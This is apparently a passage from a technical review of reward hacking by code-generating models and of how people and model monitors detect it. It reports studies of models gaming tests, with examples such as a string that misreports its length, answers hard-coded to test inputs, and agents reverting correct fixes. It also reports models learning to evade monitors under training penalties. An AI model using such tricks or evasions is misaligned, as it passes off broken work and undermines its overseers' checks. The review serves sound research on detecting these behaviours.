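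The earlier study is more useful as evidence about long searches, because its definition and models stayed the same throughout. The gap between the share of tasks with an apparent improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. Most of the real improvements seem to have come from early steps, with later steps mostly raising the visible score.

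Zhao and colleagues also tried asking the model to review its own search for signs of hacking. When they did this after each apparent improvement, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set of tasks, which involved problems such as scheduling and packing.

### Python puzzles with the checker in the prompt

The studies so far all use agents that receive some feedback. In an informal test published on a personal website, models could see the whole checker but wrote each program in one go. About 80 open-weight models each wrote 10 programs for each of 250 Python puzzles. The prompt contained a function that checks an answer, and the model had to write a function that returns an answer the checker accepts.

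One puzzle requires a string of exactly three characters that appears more than eight times in the digits of $8^{2888}$. A model returned the single character "8" in a special kind of string that reports its length as 3. The checker used this reported length and accepted the answer.

Most of the models almost never did this. About 10 to 15 models produced nearly all the hacks, and most of those models were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In every comparison within a model family, the reasoning version hacked 2 to 23 times as often. Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, produced 5 hacks in 2,500 programs (0.2%), while its two reasoning versions produced 102 and 114 (4.1% and 4.6%).

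These counts depend on a program that searches code for suspicious patterns, such as classes that redefine how Python compares or adds objects. The program made no errors on 70 hacks and 26 honest solutions labelled by hand, but its developers had refined it on hand-labelled examples, so this isn't a fair test of its accuracy. It flagged only 5 of 2,500 programs from Phi-4, which is better evidence that it rarely mistakes honest code for a hack. It could still miss hacks that don't match its patterns.

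The design of the puzzles limits how far the rates apply to other tasks. A program that returns a stored answer is correct here as long as the answer really satisfies the checker, so special-casing isn't a hack, and only tricks that interfere with Python or the checker count. A small share of the puzzles also have no valid answer, so every program that passes them is a hack.

The comparison between reasoning and other models doesn't isolate the effect of training either. Phi-4 and its reasoning versions are separately trained models, but some other pairs appear to be a single model with reasoning switched on or off. The reasoning models' higher rates could therefore come from training that rewards passing tests, from longer reasoning that gives more chances to find a trick, or from both.

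### Rare hacks and trained habits

The same hack can turn up in a batch because sampling found something very unlikely or because training had already made it likely. Drawing fewer programs helps mainly in the first case. If a model writes a hack once in 10,000 programs, stopping after 100 will usually avoid it. If training has raised the rate to one in ten, a batch of ten programs will contain the hack about 65% of the time.

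*EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation and safety problems by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), describes a comparison of two related models on a benchmark of tool-use tasks. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a loophole in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. At those rates, ten independent attempts would include at least one exploit 6% of the time for DeepSeek-V3 and 78% of the time for R1-Zero. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that the comparison covers only one model family and one set of tasks, and that different kinds of hacking, such as exploiting visible tests and manipulating the test environment, "should not be pooled into one rate".

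In theory, rewarding a model for passing the tests on a single task need not change the share of hacks among its passing programs. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards the model but penalises it for moving away from its original probabilities. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of program $x$, $r(x)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

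$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A hack that passes and a correct program that passes earn the same reward, so training multiplies both of their probabilities by the same factor. The share of hacks among passing programs stays the same, just as it does when someone draws more samples and keeps the ones that pass.

In practice, what the model learns on one task carries over to others. Copying expected answers into the code works on any task with visible tests, whereas a correct solution to one contest problem may not help with the next. Training can therefore make a hack more likely on a task the model has never seen, before anyone samples or selects programs for it. For example, Khalifa and colleagues' model hacked HumanEval tasks more often after training on an arithmetic puzzle.

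None of the agents in *SpecBench* or the Terminal-Bench study used a pure base model. One example can't show whether the table used in place of a compiler was a rare idea that AIDE happened to keep or something Codex often writes when it can't finish a task. To find out, one would need to know how many of the independent Codex runs produced such a table, counting each run once however many copies it contains.

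The most direct check for a new batch is to sample from the generator and from an earlier version of it that was not trained on test results. Both should get the same prompts, with and without the tests visible. Comparing the models shows the effect of training, and comparing the prompts shows the effect of seeing the tests. The count should include hacks that fail the tests as well as those that pass. It should also cover only programs written before any feedback, so that hacks carried over from earlier rounds don't inflate it.

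The earlier model may need many samples, because showing with 95% confidence that its hack rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent samples with no hacks.

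## Having people read the code

Someone has to read the code to count hacks, so the count's reliability depends on how often readers miss hacks and how often they mistake legitimate programs for hacks.

### A procedure for reading a batch

The reader needs the specification, the filter tests and the code. Without the tests, a reader can't tell whether a number in the program comes from the task or from a test. The reader should not know which model wrote the program, how the program did on held-out tests or what another reader thought of it. A reader who already knows that a program is wrong will look harder for something suspicious.

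It makes sense to start with the signs that take only seconds to check. These include copied test values and input-specific branches, both on the checklist from Yao and colleagues, as well as unused parameters and stubs (functions that return a fixed value or do nothing). A 0 or a 1 in both the code and the tests means little, but a long or unusual value in both is suspicious. A branch may also identify a test input indirectly, for example by its length.

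A script can find most of these signs and mark them for the reader. The checklist requires every check to be recorded as clean, suspicious, confirmed or unavailable, so that a check nobody could carry out isn't mistaken for a clean result.

The reader then follows one filter test through the code, works out what the program would do with a slightly different input, and writes down a label. The reader should run the program on altered inputs only after this, and change the label if necessary. Keeping both labels separates what the reader learned by reading the code from what they learned by running it.

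Some hacks leave no sign in the finished code. In *BAITBENCH*, two model judges agreed that 681 runs on machine-learning tasks were hacks, but at least one judge found the exploit directly visible in the agent's submission in only 409 of them. On one task, the judges relied on the record of the agent's work to identify all 41 hacks they agreed on. An agent that tries many models and keeps the one with the luckiest score can submit normal code. Programs written in one pass have no such history, so the code itself is the main evidence.

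#### Measuring the reader

Two rates describe a reader's accuracy. The hit rate $d$ is the share of hacks that the reader flags, and the false alarm rate $a$ is the share of other programs that the reader flags by mistake. If a share $\pi$ of the batch are hacks, the chance that a flagged program really is one is

$$P(\text{hack} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}.$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 passing programs are hacks, and a reader flags 90% of the hacks and 5% of the other programs. The reader then flags 9 hacks and about 50 other programs, so only 15% of the flagged programs are hacks. These false alarms are tolerable if someone checks the 59 flagged programs again. The missed hack is a bigger problem, because nobody will look at it again.

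A normal batch contains too few hacks to measure a reader's hit rate, so someone has to mix in programs with known labels. Real hacks from the same generator are better for this than handwritten ones, which may be more obvious. If a reader finds all 20 hacks in the set, the true hit rate is at least 86% with 95% confidence. The set should also include ordinary bugs, with their own false alarm rate, because calling a bug a hack is a different mistake from rejecting a correct program. The measured hit rate is probably too high, because hacks are rarer in normal batches and a reader may pay less attention after 200 programs without one.

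The results should also include the time spent on each program. A reader who finds every hack but takes an hour per program can't be compared directly with one who finds half of them but spends only five minutes on each.

### Three ways a program can stand out

A reader may notice a program because its style is untidy, its structure is odd, or its behaviour contradicts the specification. Suppose the task is to sort a string of number words, from "zero" to "nine", into numerical order. The filter tests use the inputs "three one two" and "five four". All three programs below pass both tests.

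The first has an untidy style.

```python
def sort_words(s):
    L="zero one two three four five six seven eight nine".split()
    q=[L.index(w) for w in s.split()];q.sort();x=""
    for i in q: x=x+L[i]+" "
    return x[:-1]
```

Its names are uninformative and it packs several steps into one line, but it is correct.

The second has an odd structure.

```python
def sort_words(text):
    if len(text) == 13:
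        return "one two three"
    return "four five"
```

This code is a hack because it ignores the words, and the number 13 makes sense only as the length of the first test input. Its names and layout are fine, so someone checking only its style would find nothing wrong.

The third is tidy, and a reader could easily approve it.

```python
def sort_words(text):
    digits = ["zero", "one", "two", "three", "four",
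              "five", "six", "seven", "eight", "nine"]
    words = text.split()
    return " ".join(digit for digit in digits if digit in words)
```

The program goes through the ten words in order and keeps those that appear in the input. It lists each word only once, so for "two two one" it returns "one two". This is a simplified version of a Code Llama 7B program that Stroebl and colleagues found among their false positives. The bug is an ordinary one, since someone who had never seen the tests could have made the same mistake.

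Odd structure is the most useful of these signs for finding hacks, but it doesn't prove that a program is one. The third program would be correct if it repeated each word as often as the word occurs in the input, yet it would still look odd because it would produce sorted output without sorting anything. In contrast, a reader would easily notice the 2,900-line table that replaced a compiler in *SpecBench*.

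A program is wrong if its behaviour contradicts the specification, but the reader has to think of an input that exposes this. Nothing obvious in the third program suggests trying a repeated word, and the aliasing bug described earlier similarly looks like ordinary code with a missing `[:]`.

### Whether wrong programs are less tidy

Style may still carry some information. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval tasks, using four prompts with different style rules: camelCase names, snake_case names, lines under 70 characters and functions under 30 lines, and a comment for every line. Each model wrote 50 programs per task for each prompt, at a temperature of 0.8, and software checked whether the programs followed the rule.

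False positives followed the instructions less often than correct programs did, for every model and on all four measures. The rules were so strict that one GPT-4o program broke the camelCase rule because of a single variable called `str_num`.

Nobody labelled the false positives in this experiment as hacks or bugs, and most of them probably had ordinary bugs, like the ten that Stroebl and colleagues read, so the result doesn't show that hacks are untidy. A short program that returns stored answers also has fewer lines in which to break a style rule. The experiment measured how well models follow style instructions, which may differ from how tidy their code is without them. Task difficulty could also explain part of the difference, because harder tasks lead to more wrong programs and longer functions.

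Even a real difference in averages may be of little use for judging a single program. Suppose 20% of the passing programs are false positives, and that 80% of correct programs and 70% of false positives follow some rule. A passing program that breaks the rule has a 27% chance of being a false positive, only slightly more than the 20% chance for a passing program picked at random. Rejecting every program that breaks the rule would remove only 30% of the false positives, and would also discard 20% of the correct programs.

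### How often people approve wrong programs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge programs that a small coding model wrote before and after reinforcement learning. The training rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the task. The researchers chose this reward to imitate human evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs.

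The evaluators were 10 computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. The programs were written to solve 250 problems from APPS. Evaluators had 10 minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. They didn't know which version of the model had written it. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9, and a wrong one $1.

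| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Wrong programs that evaluators approved | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The second row covers only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so its two columns compare programs written for the same problems. Evaluators approved more programs overall after training, although the model had barely improved at solving the problems. The error rate rose for nine of the ten evaluators, but with so few people the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.049). Lack of effort doesn't explain the result, because the evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests.

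After training, the model's wrong programs used fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. This made them harder to follow, and the evaluators relied more on their own tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, some wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one pair of programs for the same problem, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the official tests and the later one passed 26.8%, but only the later one passed every test the evaluator wrote.

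Wen and colleagues describe this as hacking the evaluators' tests, but many of the programs may have had only ordinary bugs by the labelling rules used here.

Filtering candidate programs could cause the same difficulty without any training. Every program that is kept has already passed the filter tests, so a reader who writes similar tests will see it pass again. Tests of a different kind are more useful, such as inputs with repeated words in the sorting task.

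Programmers also do poorly at the smaller task of judging assertions, which are statements of what should be true at some point in a program. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. If readers had the same rates for whole programs and one program in ten were wrong, only 17% of the programs they rejected would be wrong. The rates may not carry over, though, because judging a whole program is a different task.

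### What maintainers reject

Professional developers who know a codebase should be better judges than students reading contest programs. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers of the open-source Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

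The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, and METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers rated highly. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They couldn't run the project's automatic checks, but METR told them the patches had passed tests.

To see how consistent such verdicts are, METR also included 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests. The adjustment is uncertain, because with 47 patches the true acceptance rate for human patches could be from about 54% to 80%.

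The maintainers could give three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it doesn't fix the issue properly, it breaks other code, or its quality is too low. Only the first two could make it a false positive in the sense used here, so a rejected patch isn't necessarily wrong. But *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, The Decoder's article on the study, notes that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors. METR did not ask whether any patch was fitted to the tests, so its results don't give a hacking rate.

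Anyone planning a review can expect even experts to disagree. The 68% figure means that maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that other maintainers had found good enough to use. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in taste, since the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to acceptable. Reviewers who only have to decide whether a program is a hack should disagree less often, provided the labelling rules are clear.

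### People looking specifically for hacks

The closest study of people reading code for hacks is *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), who had Claude Opus 4.5 write records of coding sessions, some with a hack and some without. They asked for subtle hacks that emerge gradually, and for honest sessions that take some effort to recognise as honest. Three software engineers who use coding agents in their daily work then read the records independently and noted whether each contained a hack, what kind it was and how hard it was to detect.

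The engineers agreed well on whether there was a hack (Cohen's kappa of 0.78) and on its type (0.82). They rated the difficulty at 2.5 on average, on a 1-to-5 scale based on the time they needed. Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well on mechanical hacks, such as changing a test, and on hacks that depend on the wider context.

This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured the readers. Deshpande and colleagues kept about 81% of the records after this review, and the engineers rejected more in categories that depend on judgement. Some of the rejected records may have contained the hacks that people find hardest to recognise. Of the 517 that remained, 268 contained a hack, so a reader could expect one in about half of them. The records also averaged 26 messages, often with an explanation of what the model was doing, whereas someone with a batch of sampled programs usually has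 only code. Agreement between readers doesn't show that they are right, because they can all miss the same hack.

Gabor and colleagues read the code to settle the labels in *EvilGenie*. They reviewed 27 problems that a model judge or an automatic check had flagged, and only spot-checked the rest. This measures how often the automatic methods raise false alarms, but not how many hacks went unnoticed. Reading was still worth the effort, because in three cases a heuristic program by Claude Code passed both the visible and the held-out tests without solving the problem in general, so test results could not have exposed it.

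Hacks may well be easier for people to spot than ordinary bugs. A reader can recognise the 13 in the sorting program above from the code and the tests alone, but to find the missing duplicates they have to think of the right new input. The error rates from Wen and colleagues may therefore be too high for simple special-casing. They are probably a better guide to hacks that look like a real attempt, such as a cut-off chosen to suit the tests.

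### Careful reading and large batches

The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had ten minutes, which is not long for a hard contest problem. They used more than nine minutes on average, so many probably ran out of time. With an hour and a reference solution, they might have approved far fewer wrong programs. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one skill level and one time limit for programming, and that the results could differ with others.

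More time would not remove every error. METR's maintainers knew their projects and had no ten-minute limit, yet their verdicts still often differed from earlier ones. Ordinary code review also lets bugs through. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected bugs from real code changes, including some that people found only after the change was merged. The study selected bugs partly by whether a reviewer had caught them, so it can't be used to estimate the share that reviewers miss.

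The opposite objection is that nobody reads a large batch with care, so the results of careful review don't matter much. AlphaCode's first filter keeps an average of about 7,300 programs per problem. At nine minutes each, one person would need about 1,100 hours to read the programs for a single problem. Researchers in automatic program repair met this difficulty long before language models wrote most of the candidates. They call a patch that passes the tests but is wrong an overfitting patch. *ComPass* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2014 and 2022 to argue that sorting out such patches can take developers more time than the repair tool saves.

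Evidence is mixed on how carefully people review AI-generated code in everyday work. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) cites one 2025 study in which 69% of professional developers carefully review every change an agent makes, and another in which 36% of people who generate code with AI skip quality checks. The first study also found that developers on unfamiliar tasks tend to watch the program's output instead of reading each line. Watching the output would be a poor defence against hacks, because they are fitted to produce the right output.

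*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. The number of human comments per thousand lines of code also declined as automation increased. These figures are only a rough measure of attention, because a formal review can be careless and people can read code carefully without recording a review.

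The two objections matter less if people read only the programs that the system returns. A system may draw 10,000 candidates for a task but return only one. At half an hour per program, reading the results for 100 tasks takes 50 hours, which is realistic when mistakes have serious consequences. It also shows directly whether any of the code about to be used is a hack, to the extent that the reader can recognise one.

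Reading a random sample gives an estimate of the share of hacks in a whole batch. At half an hour each, 300 programs take 150 hours. If the reader catches every hack, finding none in the sample puts the share below about 1%, as in the earlier example. If the reader catches only half, the limit is about 2%. Mixing known hacks into the sample lets us measure the reader's hit rate and decide which limit to use.

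## Having models read the code

Unlike a person, a language model can read every program in a large batch. As with a human reader, the hit rate $d$ and the false alarm rate $a$ describe its accuracy. In published tests, model monitors find most simple hacks in short programs but miss many more hacks in large codebases. Even with an accurate monitor, most alarms are false when hacks are rare, and many hacks still get through when correct programs are rare.

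### What a monitor can read

The simplest monitor sees only the task description and the finished program. It can recognise a table of stored answers, but it may not notice values copied from the filter tests because it hasn't seen them. Gabor and colleagues did not show the tests to the judges in *EvilGenie*. The judge based on OpenAI's GPT-5 missed two hacks, both on a problem whose tests contained a wrong expected answer. A judge that hadn't seen this answer could mistake the hacks for ordinary bugs.

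Shetty and Jain (2025) use a monitor called HackDetector on GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make real codebases faster. They give the monitor more information: the model's patch, the tests, a human expert's patch for the same task and a short list of criteria for hacks.

A transcript records an agent's commands, test results and messages, so it can reveal tricks that leave no trace in the final code. In one example from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a set of coding tasks that only a hack can pass, the agent wrote a correct fix, saw a test fail and then reversed the fix. The final code alone could look like an ordinary design choice. A monitor that read the whole transcript still accepted it, so a monitor can miss a hack even when the transcript contains the evidence.

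Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A plan to hard-code the answers is easy to spot there, but models sometimes write hacks with no sign of them in the reasoning.

The last source of evidence is the generator's internal activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to recognise hacks from these numbers. It requires access to the generator's internals and a set of labelled examples, but it can score a program before the generator has finished writing it.

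When a model writes a program in one pass, a monitor can use the code and any reasoning the model wrote, but can use the activations only if the model is open.

### Short programs

The hacks in *EvilGenie* arose without anyone asking for them, although Gabor and colleagues made the tests easy to read and edit. They compared several model judges with human verdicts on 308 submissions from two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. On clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors, GPT-5 raised one false alarm, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, missed four hacks.

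These results rest on only 12 hacks and, going by the figures for each agent, only four of those were on clearly specified problems. A judge that finds four out of four could still have a true hit rate as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. Hacks that no method flagged would mostly have gone unnoticed.

Held-out tests added little to what the judges caught. Across these two agents and a third, Google's Gemini CLI, 14 programs passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. A check for edited or deleted test files was even worse at finding wrong programs. It flagged only Gemini CLI runs, and the submitted program was correct in every one. Three other heuristic programs, mentioned earlier, passed every test, so only a judge reading the code could catch them.

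Zhong and colleagues collected many more hacks by making the tasks impossible. They had a model change the tests to contradict the task description, for example by requiring a prime-checking function to return False for 7. Some tasks had one wrong expected answer, and others had two tests with different expected answers for the same input. They instructed agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if a test was wrong. Any program that passed was therefore a hack, so nobody had to label the hacks by hand. Nobody requested these hacks either, but they may differ from hacks on solvable tasks because no honest program could have passed.

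Zhong and colleagues gave 193 transcripts of successful hacks on short contest problems to two monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The monitors caught 86–89% of the hacks.

### Large codebases and subtle hacks

The same monitors did much worse on 2,371 transcripts of hacks in SWE-bench codebases. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Zhong and colleagues found that some of the missed hacks were sophisticated and had plausible engineering reasons behind them, and could not tell whether the agent had invented the reason or misunderstood the task.

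They also ran the monitors on the original, solvable tasks. Most of the flagged transcripts they checked by hand were real hacks, so the share flagged there is only an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

Gabor and colleagues compare their *EvilGenie* results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5 on longer and more complex tasks. METR's monitor missed 16.7% of hacks, the same share as the GPT-5 judge in *EvilGenie* when ambiguous problems are included. But METR's false alarm rate was 4.6%, compared with 1% in *EvilGenie*. Task complexity may therefore increase false alarms as well as misses, although the two monitors may also have used different definitions of a hack.

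Models recognise some kinds of hack more reliably than others. Deshpande and colleagues tested them on TRACE, the set of coding records described earlier, for which a model wrote deliberately subtle hacks. On a scale from 0 to 1 for naming the right type of hack, models scored roughly 0.6 to 0.95 on mechanical types, such as edited tests and code aimed at particular test cases, but 0 to 0.4 on types that depend on context, such as leaked information and misuse of tools. Special-casing is one of the easier types, which helps anyone checking a batch of single programs.

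HackDetector looks for hacks that arose naturally in models' attempts to speed up real codebases. Shetty and Jain report that about 30% of attempts were hacks on average (their introduction gives 30% as the maximum for any model), and that 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. They don't report a hit rate or false alarm rate for HackDetector. They tuned it by checking hundreds of the hacks it had flagged, which helps reduce false alarms but can't show how many hacks it missed.

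Shetty and Jain found that the hack rate fell as they required larger speed-ups, and they conclude that most of the hacks were crude. In the GPU kernels discussed earlier, by contrast, hacks could produce the highest scores. Shetty and Jain's measured hack rate would also fall if their monitor mainly detected crude hacks, so the result doesn't show that subtle hacks were rare.

### Voting and comparing

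HackDetector takes the majority of several independent GPT-5 verdicts on each patch. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it makes the judge even more likely to miss the hacks it usually misses. Suppose the judge's errors are independent from one run to the next. If it recognises a hack 80% of the time, a majority of five verdicts catches that hack 94% of the time. If it recognises another hack only 20% of the time, the majority catches it 6% of the time.

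Using several different models may not help much more than running one model several times. In the study by Deshpande and colleagues, the three best models agreed on 90.9% of verdicts, while repeated runs of a single model agreed on 90.1%. This suggests that different models miss many of the same hacks.

Comparing several records at once helped more. GPT-5.2, the best judge in the study, scored 45% when it read each record alone and 63% when it read them in groups. These scores are macro F1, which combines misses and false alarms and averages the results for hacked and honest records. Deshpande and colleagues call the score a detection rate, but it isn't the share of hacks found. On a set with this mix of records, a judge that raised no false alarms and found only one hack in eight would score about 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 likewise raised no false alarms on single records but missed most of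 the hacks, and it gained the most from reading in groups.

Models got better at naming the type of hack when they read five records together instead of one, but reading ten added little. They also did better when 90% of the records in a group were honest than when 25% were. Reading records in groups should therefore work better when hacks are rare. On a hard task where hacks outnumber correct programs, a correct program might look like the exception.

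### Reading the generator's activations

Jiang and colleagues built HackTrace, a monitor that reads a model's activations, and collected 173,561 coding attempts to train and test it. The attempts came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which worked on CodeContests problems with up to three rounds of test feedback per attempt. The model could edit the tests in one set-up and only read them in the other. Most of the hacks came from attempts where the model was prompted to hack. The prompts for both set-ups told it to pass the tests by any means, and the read-only prompt added that a program could simply recognise the example inputs.

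One version of the monitor computes a score $u_i$ for each token $i$ of the model's last answer,

$$u_i = w^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}\big([h_{18}[i];\, h_{24}[i]]\big) + b,$$

where $h_{18}[i]$ and $h_{24}[i]$ are the activations at layers 18 and 24, LN puts them on a common scale, and $w$ and $b$ are values learned from labelled attempts. The monitor then averages the eight highest token scores. A few suspicious tokens can therefore give a long program a high score.

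The table shows the share of hacks that each monitor found when Jiang and colleagues set its threshold for a false alarm rate of 1%.

| Monitor | All attempts | Model could edit the tests | Read-only tests, passing programs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked whether the final files take a shortcut | 68% | 6% | 99% |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 75% | 93% | 88% |
| Activation probe | 92% | 71% | 100% |
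| Activation probes and file features combined | 99% | 98% | 100% |

The last column comes closest to a batch of passing programs. There, a small model answering a yes-or-no question did almost as well as the probe. These hacks were unusually easy to read, though, because 93% of the hacked programs in the read-only set-up had a comment naming the shortcut. When the model could edit the tests, asking the same question found only 6% of the hacks, while using simple features, including a comparison of the tests before and after, found 93%, so a monitor that reads code shouldn't replace a check for changed files.

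Jiang and colleagues tested the monitors on hacks that nobody had prompted, though they don't sort the hacks by subtlety. When they removed the permission to hack from the read-only prompt, the share of attempts that were hacks fell from about 22% to 0.9%, or 37 in 4,000. With their thresholds unchanged, the activation monitors found 70–87% of the 37 hacks and flagged 0.1–0.4% of the honest attempts. The monitors seem to miss more hacks when the generator has no permission to hack, although 37 is a small sample. Where the model could edit the tests, removing the phrase about passing them by any means did not reduce hacking.

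HackTrace is also meant to recognise failed hacks, which matters more for training than for judging a batch. On programs that passed read-only tests, probes trained on all attempted hacks were about as accurate as probes trained only on successful ones.

Reading activations is also faster. The combined monitor took about 8 milliseconds per attempt, compared with 36 for the model that read the files. The probe can also score unfinished answers. Halfway through the last answer, a hacked attempt scored higher than an honest attempt at the same problem about 92% of the time. Someone drawing thousands of candidates could use this to abandon suspicious ones early, though they would also lose some honest ones.

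### What a flag is worth

The table shows how a hypothetical monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false alarm rate would perform on two batches of 10,000 passing programs. In the first batch, 0.74% of the programs are hacks, the rate among the passing Terminal-Bench attempts described earlier. The second has 46%, as in the earlier example with an easy task, a hard task and 10,000 candidates for each.

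| | 0.74% hacks | 46% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks in the batch | 74 | 4,600 |
| Hacks flagged | 67 | 4,140 |
| Other programs flagged | 199 | 108 |
| Share of flags that are right | 25% | 97% |
| Hacks missed | 7 | 460 |

When hacks are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than finding the last few hacks. In the first batch, a perfect hit rate would raise the share of flags that are correct only from 25% to 27%, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 77%.

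The published figures show the same effect. METR found hacks in 18 of 789 attempts by GPT-5. At that rate, and with the error rates Gabor and colleagues quote, only about 30% of flags would be right. Jiang and colleagues' activation probe did better on the unprompted hacks, although they were rarer. It flagged 27 of the 37 hacks and only about four of the 3,963 honest attempts, so about 87% of its flags were right.

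The hacking rate can be estimated from the share of flagged programs using the same correction as for imperfect held-out tests. The monitor's hit rate and false alarm rate replace the shares of wrong and correct programs that the tests reject. With the assumed error rates, the estimated hacking rate is about 1.1% if the monitor flags 3% of programs, and 32% if it flags 30%. The correction therefore matters mainly when the flagged share is close to the false alarm rate.

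The set-up can greatly change the hacking rate, and therefore the value of a flag. On short tasks with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's hacking rate from 92% to 1% with stricter instructions. On the larger codebases, letting it stop and ask for human help lowered the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought successful hacking close to zero for the models they tried, but those models also did worse on the original tasks.

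### Rejecting flagged programs

A system can reject every program that the monitor flags. If a share $\pi$ of the batch were hacks before this step, the share among the accepted programs is

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-a)}.$$

Rejection lowers the share of hacks from 0.74% to 0.08% in one of the batches above and from 46% to 8% in the other. In both cases, it divides the odds that a program is a hack by about ten.

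A monitor may not be enough on a hard task. In the earlier example, 91% of the programs returned for the hard task were hacks. If the system keeps sampling until the monitor accepts a program, that share falls only to about 50%, and the system needs about 5,000 candidates on average instead of 900. As before, drawing more candidates doesn't change the share.

Rejecting the programs a monitor flags also changes the mix of hacks that remain. Suppose a batch contains 80 simple tables of answers, of which the monitor finds 95%, and 20 subtle hacks, of which it finds 40%. The accepted programs then include 4 tables and 12 subtle hacks, so the share of hacks that are subtle rises from 20% to 75%.

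Running the same monitor again would probably find few of the hacks it has already accepted. Altered inputs or new held-out tests are more likely to expose them. These hacks are also harder for people to spot than those in the original batch, so a hit rate measured on typical hacks will overestimate how many people catch when they read only the accepted programs.

The system could instead return the passing program with the lowest suspicion score, but this has the same weakness as choosing the fastest program, because the system will return a hack if even one scores lower than all the legitimate programs.

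### Penalties during training

Rejection leaves the generator as it was. A developer can also train the generator to avoid hacks by subtracting a penalty from its reward. Jiang and colleagues used

$$\text{reward} = R - \lambda\psi,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the monitor's score from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A hack that passes and gets the highest score earns $1-\lambda$. An honest attempt that fails earns about 0. Unless $\lambda$ is greater than 1, even a hack that the monitor is certain about pays at least as well as an honest failure.

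Without a penalty, hacks made up 82–91% of passing programs after training (an appendix gives 93% for one setting). The prompt still permitted recognising the example inputs, which probably contributed to these high rates. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, hacks fell to 1–5% of passing programs, and honest passing programs rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, hacks still made up 81% of passing programs.

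The strong penalties reduced hacks, but roughly two in five of the honest programs that passed the visible tests were still wrong, presumably because of ordinary bugs. Honest programs that passed both the visible and hidden tests made up 16–17% of attempts, and those that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones made up another 9–12%.

False alarms are also more harmful in training than in filtering. Jiang and colleagues compared HackTrace with a probe that reads the model's activations after it is asked whether it answered truthfully. In one setting, late in training, the probe penalized honest passing programs by about 2 on average, twice the reward for passing. The model increasingly left its final solution files empty, reaching 90% of them by step 360. Retraining the probe on more complete labels prevented this.

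Other results are less favourable to penalties. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole in the scoring. The model learned to hack during training, without being prompted to. Most runs still ended in hacking despite penalties from a general-purpose probe or a language-model judge. A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it worked during training. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more hacking but more often taught the model to evade the monitor. Easier training problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor.

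Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made their errors at random. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors leave no pattern for the model to learn during training. Random errors have no such advantage in filtering, where random and systematic errors at the same average rates leave the same share of hacks in the accepted programs.

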